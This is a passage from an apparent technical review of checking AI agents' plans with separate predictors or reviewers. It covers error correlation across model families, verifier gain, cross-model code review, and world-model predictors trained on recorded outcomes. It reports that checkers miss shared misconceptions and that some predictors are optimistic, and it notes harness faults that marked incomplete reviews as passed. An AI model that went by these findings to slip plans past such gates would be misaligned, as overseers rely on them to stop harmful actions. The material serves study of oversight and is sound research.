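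To remove the effect of guessing, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four orders. A weak excess remained, near the 5% significance threshold. It disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two closely related pairs (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). Ali chose these pairs after seeing the data and didn't test why they fail together, but the result is consistent with shared errors being concentrated in models of the same lineage.

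This doesn't overturn the findings on models from different developers. Ali tested whether scores on groups of questions rise and fall together, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, and two models can often give the same wrong answer without any such groups. Ali's test was also not very sensitive, detecting a second skill half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of simulations. Letter preferences probably inflate agreement among weak models, but they are unlikely to explain why agreement rises with accuracy, since accurate models guess less often.

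### Forecasts of real events

Asking models for a probability avoids answer letters, and predicting events is closer to a consequence predictor's work than answering exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question with its background description and returned a probability $p$. Spiro defined the error as $p - o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three work almost like a single forecaster with some noise.

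Spiro warns that the models may have learned some of the outcomes during training. He flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, which applied to 154 questions (27.1%). Without those, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. The filter can't find outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

A more serious problem is that every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose that two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities at random and separately, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation $s$. Their errors still correlate, because both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't:

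$$\mathrm{Corr}(e_1, e_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o) + s^2}.$$

If half of the events happen, $\mathrm{Var}(o)$ is 0.25. With $s = 0.2$ the correlation is 0.86, higher than for any of Spiro's pairs, even though the forecasters have nothing in common. So a correlation of 0.77 between models is not evidence of shared misconceptions by itself. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors he says typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is only fair if those figures were calculated in the same way. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the problem. A third test by Kim and colleagues has the same weakness, because they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and subtracted the same human rating from each model's.

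Spiro's other results don't depend on that correlation. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 points (Claude), 12 points (GPT-4o) and 14 points (Gemini) on average. In a gate, the effect of this bias would depend on the question. The predictor would approve too many plans if asked whether a plan will succeed, and block too many if asked whether it will destroy any invoices.

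The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score (the mean squared error) of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. At least some of the models' mistakes were therefore about events that could have been foreseen. But the crowd could follow the news and the models could not, so some of the models' shared errors may come from missing facts rather than false beliefs.

### Weights, data and difficulty

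Shared weights are the best-established cause of shared misconceptions, because Eisenstein's experiment changed nothing else. Models from the same pretraining run missed 41% to 73% of the overestimate that models from other runs exposed. Those percentages leave out errors common to all the runs, which separate pretraining can't expose.

Some of those errors were large. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chat models to earn high scores, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for the average of all five, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long, and summaries from models trained for factual accuracy lost their numbers. Combining five separately pretrained reward models prevented none of this, although it improved the choice of summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an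 ordinary one 90.0% of the time when models from five pretraining runs were combined to choose it, 87.3% when the five came from the same run and 85.3% when a single model was used. The persistent errors must come from something that all of the runs shared, such as the web text, the human preferences or the method, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Image classifiers differ most in their errors when they were trained on different large datasets. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard classifier with dozens of others, almost all of similar accuracy, and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. Changing the random starting point made the least difference. Changing the training settings made more, followed by changing the architecture and the learning objective, and models trained on other large datasets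 differed most. CLIP, which learned from a separately collected set of images, was better than the standard classifier at human-made objects but worse at nature. Averaging the standard classifier, at 76.5% accuracy, with the most differently trained model, at 75.5%, gave 83.4%. The models with a different dataset often had a different learning objective as well, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the data.

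Language model developers have less room to differ, since they all train on much the same public text. In Spiro's data, on technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the models overestimated the chance of an event by 25 points on average, and so did the human forecasters. Across five topics, the models' biases and the forecasters' correlated at 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. This is weak evidence, because there were only five topics and the resemblance disappeared for questions that resolved later, but the idea is plausible on other grounds.

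None of these studies changed a language model's training text while keeping everything else the same, so they can't separate the effects of data and difficulty. The combined effect is large. In the Hugging Face results, two typical models from different developers with different architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. For two models with the same developer and architecture, the figure was about 54%. Chance alone would produce 12.7%, so about two thirds of the agreement beyond chance is present even between models with no known relationship. Some of that agreement arises because question writers choose wrong options that look tempting. A predictor that writes its own forecast doesn't choose from such options, but some wrong forecasts are just as tempting, such as that only the inactive customers will go.

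## Does a checker from another model family catch more?

A checker sees a finished answer and accepts or rejects it, so it may spot a flaw in an answer it couldn't have produced, or accept a mistake it wouldn't have made. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how these judgments depend on the relationship between the checker and the model it checks. They used 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, both as solvers and as verifiers, their term for checkers. The nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Each verifier received a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned in writing and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

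### Verifier gain

Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate and adds nothing. Lu and colleagues measured instead how much the verifier improves the solver. Suppose the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are right approaches the verifier's precision, meaning the share of right answers among all those it accepts. Verifier gain is that precision minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver's accuracy is $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $m$ of wrong ones, then

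$$\text{Gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,m} - a.$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 right and 28 wrong. Its precision is 65.9%, a gain of 5.9 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If it accepted only 30% of wrong answers, it would let 12 through, and the gain would be 21.8 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gain of zero, however strict it is.

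Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of models that solved and verified problems, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the actual gains fairly well, and more closely after ten attempts than after three.

The share $m$ is the conditional miss rate, and for a gate it is more informative than the gain. In the example of a thousand plans, 95% were harmless before any check. If neither predictor raises false alarms, the share of harmless plans among those passed rises to 97.0% with the predictor on the planner's base model and to 98.3% with the one from another family. The gains differ by only 1.3 percentage points, although the first predictor passes 29 harmful plans and the second 16.

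### Checking oneself, a sibling or an unrelated model

Lu and colleagues had models verify their own answers, answers from models of other sizes in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger within a family, and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

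The strongest reasoning models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models had already checked their answers while solving, so they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model corrects the errors it can recognise before it answers, most of the remaining errors will be ones it can't recognise, so checking again will catch few of them. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because it covers only four families and they differ in many other ways.

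Comparing models before and after reasoning training gives more direct evidence. The training improved solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After training, models in both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, while their gains from checking other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

They also measured how similar 12 models' solutions were. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and averaged the similarity between each pair of models' embeddings across all problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Among the 108 pairs from different families, gain fell significantly as similarity rose. Embeddings also reflect style, so two models that both reason at length may have similar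 embeddings without sharing any false beliefs.

These averages probably overstate the benefit of switching families. A strong model checking itself has to find a strong solver's remaining errors, which are likely to be subtle, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker and make more obvious errors. Lu and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Jin and colleagues did, in their regression on medical images, and still found that all six of their models favoured their own wrong answers.

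A family in this study also isn't the same as a base model. Lu and colleagues counted the base and fine-tuned versions of a model as two families. Their four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model. Some pairs in the other-family group therefore share a base model, as a planner and a separately fine-tuned predictor would. If shared weights increase the miss rate, these pairs make the advantage of other families look smaller than it is. We can't tell from the averages whether such a planner and predictor would have a miss rate closer to that of same-family pairs or other-family pairs.

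### Where checking is easier than solving

The gain also depended on the task, and was largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each row, column and box. Verifiers helped less with questions on common sense, social science and natural science, because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Similarly, the obvious way to check a matrix multiplication is to multiply again.

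Forecasting a plan's effects mostly belongs in the harder group. To predict what the delete command does, the predictor needs the fact the planner got wrong, which is when cascade rules take effect. Tracing a cascade through twenty linked tables is more like matrix multiplication, because the predictor has to repeat the whole calculation. Logic errors, such as steps in the wrong order, belong in the easier group.

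Rejecting a plan is also easier than approving it. One broken policy is enough to reject it, and once a checker has pointed to the invoice table, anyone can confirm the problem. Approval requires ruling out every harm, and a written plan, unlike a completed Sudoku grid, doesn't contain all the evidence needed to show that it is correct. A predictor from another family may help by pointing to a table that the planner's model would have overlooked, even if it is no better at approving plans.

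### A fresh session or a second model

Lu and colleagues' verifiers judged answers to test questions, which are much shorter than most plans. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used longer material: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song compared ten review conditions, with 90 sessions in each. In four of them Claude reviewed its own work. In the other six, the reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that matched a planted error. These are the results for the Claude conditions and for the outside reviewers without the request:

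| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session without the request | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
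| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4's F1 score was not significantly higher than Claude's in a fresh session without the request, though Song notes that this doesn't show the two are equal. Gemini Flash, despite coming from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the session that produced it.

The results for pairs of reviews were clearer. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Both pairs included the same first Claude review, which found 56 errors. Of the 94 it missed, GPT-5.4 found 29 (31%) and a second Claude review found 8 (9%). But GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all errors, so the two models' misses overlapped more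 than they would have by chance.

GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was the better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the material where all sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that isn't significant. The mixed pair's 56.7% was also its best result. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the pairs' results depended on which runs Song combined. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

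The results also depended on the type of material. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions had higher F1 scores than all four Claude conditions. On the programs, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. Song did not test these differences for significance, but the program results give little reason to expect an outside model to be better at reviewing a database command.

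By Song's keyword count, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool associated with Claude didn't exist. A predictor from another developer could likewise stop a harmless plan because it doesn't recognise one of the planner's tools.

Like Tsui's test with planted errors, the experiment can't show what happens when the writer and reviewer share a misconception, because Claude inserted the errors itself and recorded the right answers, according to Song's logs. This is an important advantage for a same-model reviewer. On the other hand, Claude may have found more errors than it was credited with, because the program that matched reports to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first fresh-session run were in English.

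Song's paper is also a single-author preprint without formal peer review, and the records of Claude's reviews don't include the model's raw output. Song has already had to revise a claim based on these records. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that Claude was better at finding errors in a fresh session than in the session that produced the work. Song later found that 92% of the findings recorded for one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run. The fresh session's lead in F1 then shrank to 1.5 points (28.6% against 27.1%, p = 0.26). Song had also written that the fresh session ranked highest in all three runs, but it did so only in the first.

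Reviewing in a fresh session is still significantly better than reviewing a second time in the same session. This result supports a fresh session less strongly than the earlier experiments did, in which models corrected an error more readily when someone else appeared to have written it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh session, because the fresh reviewer didn't have the original request.

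### Mistakes that the models made themselves

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code, most of which contained bugs that language models had actually produced. Artificial bugs made the reviewers look safer than they were. The reviewers rarely missed either kind of bug but often rejected correct designs. They did this much less when they reasoned before giving a verdict rather than after. Some of their correct verdicts rested on false claims about the design.

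Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, studied errors that the writing model had made unprompted. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, all published after the models' training data ended. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. Hidden tests decided which programs were right:

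| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Programs right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Switching to the other developer's model helped when that model was the better programmer. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts, while GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them itself. Claude made only 10 errors, too few to compare the reviewers on, and neither reviewer fixed more than 3. But GPT-5.5 broke so many of Claude's correct programs that its review did significantly more harm than good. In a gate, these broken programs correspond to false alarms.

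GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own wrong drafts, so it could evidently solve many of those problems. Some of the fixes may be luck, because a reviewer that rewrites a program gets a second attempt at the problem. The experiment therefore measures solving as well as checking. A predictor that can only approve or reject a plan wouldn't get a second attempt.

*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four other advantages a same-model checker can have. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up evidence for that claim, and follow checklists built from past failures. Some of these would help with the delete command. If one attempt in five predicts that the invoices will disappear, the predictor can use the disagreement to decide what to look up, even if most attempts share the planner's misunderstanding. None of the four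 depends on using the same model, so the outside reviewer must have them too for the comparison to be fair.

Evidence from working software teams is scarcer. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 reviews at one company in which models from up to four providers examined the same work. The models found 154 confirmed problems, of which 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Models from one provider found 33.6% of the problems on average, and models from two providers together found 57.1%.

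There are three reasons to be cautious about those figures. A Claude model that was one of the reviewers also helped draft the answer key, which consists almost entirely of problems the reviewers had found. Only two to four models reviewed each piece of work, yet the coverage figures count all 154 problems, so a second provider gets credit for finding problems in work that the first never reviewed. Stone also had no repeated reviews by the same model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from a second look rather than a second provider. Still, Claude sometimes reviewed, in a separate session, code that Claude had written. It missed some defects that other families caught, but found six that no other reviewer did.

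Some bugs can't be caught by any model that sees only the proposed change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on real changes to software projects. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged, but 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. Part of the drop came from projects that had more bugs a reviewer couldn't confirm without knowing the rest of the code.

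### Pairings already in use

Developers have begun to offer tools that pair models from two companies. In April, GitHub (2026) introduced Rubber Duck as an experimental feature of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model runs the session, a GPT model reviews its work at selected points, including after it drafts a plan and before it carries the plan out. GitHub's reason is that a model reviewing its own work still has the same training biases. In May, GitHub added the reverse pairing, in which a Claude model reviews sessions run by GPT models.

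The only performance figures come from GitHub. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from real projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks that involve three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub reports no trial with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using another model family.

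GitHub's examples are more interesting for plan checking, because in two of them the reviewer forecast effects. In one, it recognised that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In the other, it found three files that still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote, so the email confirmation pages would have failed without warning once the change went live. This resembles the invoices, which depend on customer records the planner was about to delete. However, vendors choose their best examples, and these don't show how many such effects the reviewer missed.

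OpenAI offers a similar pairing from the other direction. On 30 March 2026 it released a plugin that lets users of Anthropic's Claude Code ask OpenAI's Codex for a review and includes an experimental gate (*codex-plugin-cc*, 2026). In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this kind of review in their own software. Codex and Claude each completed ten programming tasks, and each reviewed the other's results. The reviewer raised at least one substantive issue in 8 of the 20 cases (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). Claude Opus 5 decided which issues counted, so in every case it was judging either code or a review from its own model family. The study also had no same-provider reviewer for comparison.

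Xu and Chen also found faults in the software that connects the two models. An early version recorded a review as complete when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text and replied that it saw no problems. It also accepted a favourable verdict from a reviewer whose process had ended with an error. Both faults would have made a gate approve plans that no model had properly checked, whichever company had built the reviewer. They fixed the software to record such reviews as failures.

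## What do predictors trained on different data or built differently catch?

A model from another developer has learned from much the same text as the planner. A predictor can also learn from records of what happened, each giving the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. For a database, one record might show that deleting 300 customers also removed 2,100 invoices, when the planner believed the cascade rules would leave the invoices in place.

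A second answer from the planner's own model reveals nothing about a fact $X$ beyond what its weights $W$ and the text $C$ imply. But if a developer trains a predictor from the same base model on records $D$, its answer $Y$ depends on $D$ as well, so

$$I(X; Y \mid W, C) \le I(X; D \mid W, C).$$

The forecast can contain information about cascade rules that the planner's weights and text lack, but no more of it than the records contain. If nothing in the records depends on how cascade rules work, they add no such information and training can't correct the false belief.

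### Learning from recorded clicks

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, first measured how well ordinary models predict the effects of a click. They recorded people carrying out 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on test copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Given the current page and the correct action, a model had to choose between the true next page and a similar-looking page from the same session. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and people did far better.

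The models chose better when they were shown each action's outcome. GPT-4o picked the right action from ten 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action would lead to.

To train a separate predictor, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt 870 invented tasks on the WebArena sites and collected about 14,000 records. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a program compared the pages before and after and listed only the additions, deletions and updates. A language model turned each list into a short description. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to write that description from the current page and the action. The agent chooses actions much as WebDreamer does, but the trained predictor supplies the forecasts and a third model scores them. Success on WebArena's 812 tasks rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as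 the planner, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

They also compared several sources of forecasts on 200 of the tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner throughout:

| Source of the forecasts | Tasks completed (of 200) |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted with two examples | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to write out the whole next page | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe the changes | 44 |

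Forecasts from the planner's own model didn't help. The best trained predictor's lead of nine tasks could be chance, and that predictor differed from the planner in both model family and training. But in the WebDreamer experiments, the same small model became a better simulator after training on recorded clicks, which is further evidence that training on real records helps. Such training isn't always enough, since forecasts from the model that had to reproduce whole pages led to worse results than having no forecasts.

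The predictor still had some misconceptions after training. A computer science student examined 50 wrong forecasts and found that 42% contained something invented, such as a product that the shop doesn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page works. In one example, the predictor forecast that a search would find the right items, although the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box.

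### A gate on an irreversible purchase

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used more records and a stricter test. They collected 40,000 to 70,000 of GPT-4o's sessions in each of four text environments, including a simulated household and an online shop, and fine-tuned two small models on them. Given the history of a real session and the next action, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B predicted the exact text of the next state 99.9% of the time in the household and 79% in the shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model in general, reached 77% and 57% with three examples in its prompt. Part of this gap probably comes from formatting, because an exact match requires the right wording as well as the right facts.

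The shop has one action that the agent can't undo. Once it checks out, the session ends, even if it has bought the wrong thing. Li and colleagues had the agent simulate the checkout in a trained predictor first and go ahead only if the forecast was success. Otherwise it continued shopping. They limited the number of checks in a session, and these are the percentages of shopping tasks completed:

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 50 |
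|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 |

Every agent did better with the check, though gains of a point or two may be chance. Allowing more checks often reduced the gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to the repeated simulations, which fill the agent's context and make its behaviour less like the sessions the predictor learned from.

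This is unusually close to plan checking, because a predictor trained on records decided whether an irreversible action went ahead, and it didn't share a base model with any of the planners. But the table counts successful purchases, not the bad purchases the predictor approved, so the conditional miss rate is unknown.

### What the records leave out

A predictor is most reliable on actions like those in its training data, and a planner's mistakes may be unlike them. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated science experiments. They let an agent act inside the predictor's simulation, replayed its actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's ordinary success rate. A ratio of 1 means plans made in the simulation work as well as plans made in the real environment. When the predictor had learned only from GPT-4o's sessions, the ratio for the weaker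 GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Training on the same number of sessions from four agents raised it to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. GPT-4o-mini often took actions that didn't serve the task, and a capable agent's sessions contain few of those.

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, gathered records from the open web on a much larger scale. A program clicked at random in about 293,000 sessions. Language models explored websites freely in 38,000 more and carried out set tasks in another 94,000. Further data brought the total to 1.06 million. GPT-4o judged how well forecasts captured the effects of actions, and the largest resulting predictor scored 71.0%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.1 at 71.3%.

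Xiao and colleagues warn, however, that their predictor is too optimistic and tends to forecast whatever suits the agent's action. This may be partly because they discarded records in which an action changed nothing and kept only the successful sessions from the set tasks, so the predictor saw few failures in training. In the database clean-up, an optimistic predictor would forecast that only the inactive customers will be removed.

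Robot data has the same gap. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a video predictor on a large public collection of robot movements, most of them successful. They report that its simulations of failures were unreliable unless they also trained it on the controller's own attempts. For a plan checker, the equivalent would be records of the planner's own past plans, including the harmful ones. To get those records, someone would have to run the plans on a copy of the database or have already let them damage the real one.

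Learning to predict rare effects also takes many records. Chae and colleagues used 14,000. If one deletion in 10,000 triggers a cascade, there is about a 25% chance that 14,000 randomly chosen deletions include no cascade.

Some training records are simulated. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes Simia, a system that produced more than 90,000 steps by having a language model simulate the user, the agent and the environment. A predictor trained on such records learns from a language model's predictions instead of real outcomes. SafePred-8B has the same limitation because it was trained on other models' forecasts.

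Different training doesn't help if the predictor is too weak. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared three predictors on 24 tasks that require several online tools. The planner was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the predictors were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and AWM-4B, a small model trained in artificially generated tool environments. Another model scored the results out of 100. Without a predictor, the agent scored 36.1. A version that searched through many simulated plans scored 44.8 with its own model as predictor, 42.8 with Claude and 30.1 with AWM-4B. A simpler version that worked out one plan in simulation scored 37.5 with its own model, 42.4 with Claude and 36.4 with AWM-4B.

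The specialised predictor scored lowest in both designs, and the order of the other two depended on the design. These scores combine several qualities, such as choosing suitable tools. All six combinations of predictor and design did worse than the agent without a predictor at fulfilling the user's request.

### Records and a shared base model

A predictor can learn from records and still share the planner's base model. WebWorld appears to be built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and Xiao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 planners. Training in WebWorld's simulations raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%. If WebWorld then checked that planner's actions, the two models would share starting weights, and the planner would also have learned from WebWorld's forecasts. The planner could have picked up an error that WebWorld learned from the records, and WebWorld would be unlikely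 to flag a plan that relied on it.

The choice of websites may matter too. Xiao and colleagues took most of their web addresses from large collections of pretraining text so that the records would match what the base model had already learned. This should make training more efficient, but it also makes the records less likely to cover things that pretraining missed, such as a company's internal database.

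Code World Model (2025), an open language model for programming, is both planner and predictor. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the model's developers ran Python programs, recorded what each function did, and trained the model to predict what a program will print, what it will return and how it will end. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that this needs no separate training method, because once the records are written as text, ordinary next-token prediction teaches a model both to choose actions and to predict their results. Training on records of real runs should also make models less likely to predict a correct program's output when reading a faulty one, a tendency that Gu and colleagues found. These records are easy to collect for code, but the survey notes that this way of collecting them doesn't extend to other subjects.

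If the records go into a shared network, the planner learns from them too. In the earlier example of a thousand plans, the predictor built on the planner's base model missed 90% of the 30 misconceptions and 10% of the 20 slips. Suppose the records correct the beliefs behind 20 of the 30 misconceptions.

If only the predictor learns from the records, it catches those 20 plans but still misses 9 of the other 10 misconceptions and 2 of the slips, so 11 harmful plans pass. If the planner also learns from the records, it no longer writes those 20 plans, and the predictor again misses 9 misconceptions and 2 slips. The conditional miss rate rises from 22% in the first case (11 of 50) to 37% in the second (11 of 30) because the planner no longer makes the mistakes that were easiest to catch. The harm is the same in both cases, and the second planner needs fewer corrections.

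The calculation assumes that correcting the planner's belief reliably changes its behaviour. When it doesn't, as with the forgotten table definition, a separate check of the plan is still useful.

### Judging robots in generated video

Developers can test a robot controller inside a video predictor before using it on a real robot. The controller receives a frame and chooses a movement, and the predictor generates the frames that should follow. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails. The usual test of the predictor is the correlation between several controllers' success rates in generated video and in reality.

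*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) identifies a common weakness of these predictors, which is that their videos look realistic but hardly respond to small changes in the action. A slightly different approach can decide whether a gripper grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away. The proposed remedy starts with data collection. A controller moves the robot while a program adds random disturbances to the movements and records them. Suppose that a disturbance of size $u$ moves an object by $\beta u$ on average in the recorded video and by $\hat{\beta} u$ in the generated video. The training then adds a penalty proportional to

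$$(\beta - \hat{\beta})^2,$$

which is zero only if the generated scene responds to the disturbance as strongly as the real one and in the same direction. The actual method applies this to many features of the video at once.

The added penalty improved the predictors' correlation with real success rates in all six combinations of video model and robot, including from 0.47 to 0.79 in one and from 0.30 to 0.69 in another. When the predictors helped choose the robot's movements, task success increased by up to 8.3%. The starting video model was the same with and without the penalty, so better use of records can correct a predictor without replacing its base model. A plan checker needs the same sensitivity to small differences, because a delete command that destroys invoices may differ by a single word from one that doesn't.

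A high correlation still doesn't show that the predictor captures why a controller fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven video models in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same controllers from the same starting scenes in the generated video and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot, and compared the failures.

One comparison separates planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. If $f_{\text{ref}}(c)$ and $f_{\text{wm}}(c)$ are the shares of attempts that end in a failure of type $c$ in the reference environment and in the video model, the error over the two types is

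$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|f_{\text{ref}}(c) - f_{\text{wm}}(c)\right|.$$

Suppose a controller drops the cloth it should collect in 30 of 100 attempts and grabs the basket instead in 10. A video model that predicts 10 drops and 30 wrong grabs gets the overall failure rate right but has an error of 20 percentage points. On the 20 simulated two-armed tasks, the seven models' average errors ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. All seven, including the one that best predicted overall success rates, were also poor at predicting how controllers differ in the stage at which they fail.

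A gate can tolerate some of these errors. A forecast that the robot will fail stops the plan even if it gives the wrong reason, although the planner may then repair the wrong thing. The third comparison matters more for a gate. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of similar scenes between which the controller's real success rate dropped, for example because someone had moved the basket. In 95.2% of their predictions for such pairs on the two-armed tasks, the models understated the change in success. A model could do this by overestimating success in the harder scene or underestimating it in the easier one, and only the overestimates let harmful plans through. Either way, the model is a poor guide to which changes in a scene will make a working plan fail.

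These results are each controller's average performance over many attempts, but a gate has to judge a single plan. Even a predictor that ranks controllers perfectly could be wrong about which of a controller's attempts will fail.

### Predictors written as programs

A language model can also write a program that makes the forecasts. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for four Atari games in *Mind-Studio*. The language model writes a simulator in Python from recorded moves and a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout. Most moves only repeat what the model has already seen, so a scoring rule selects records in which something unusual happens, such as a collision or an object appearing. For one game, Dong and colleagues also made sure the selection included rare features such as ropes and conveyor belts.

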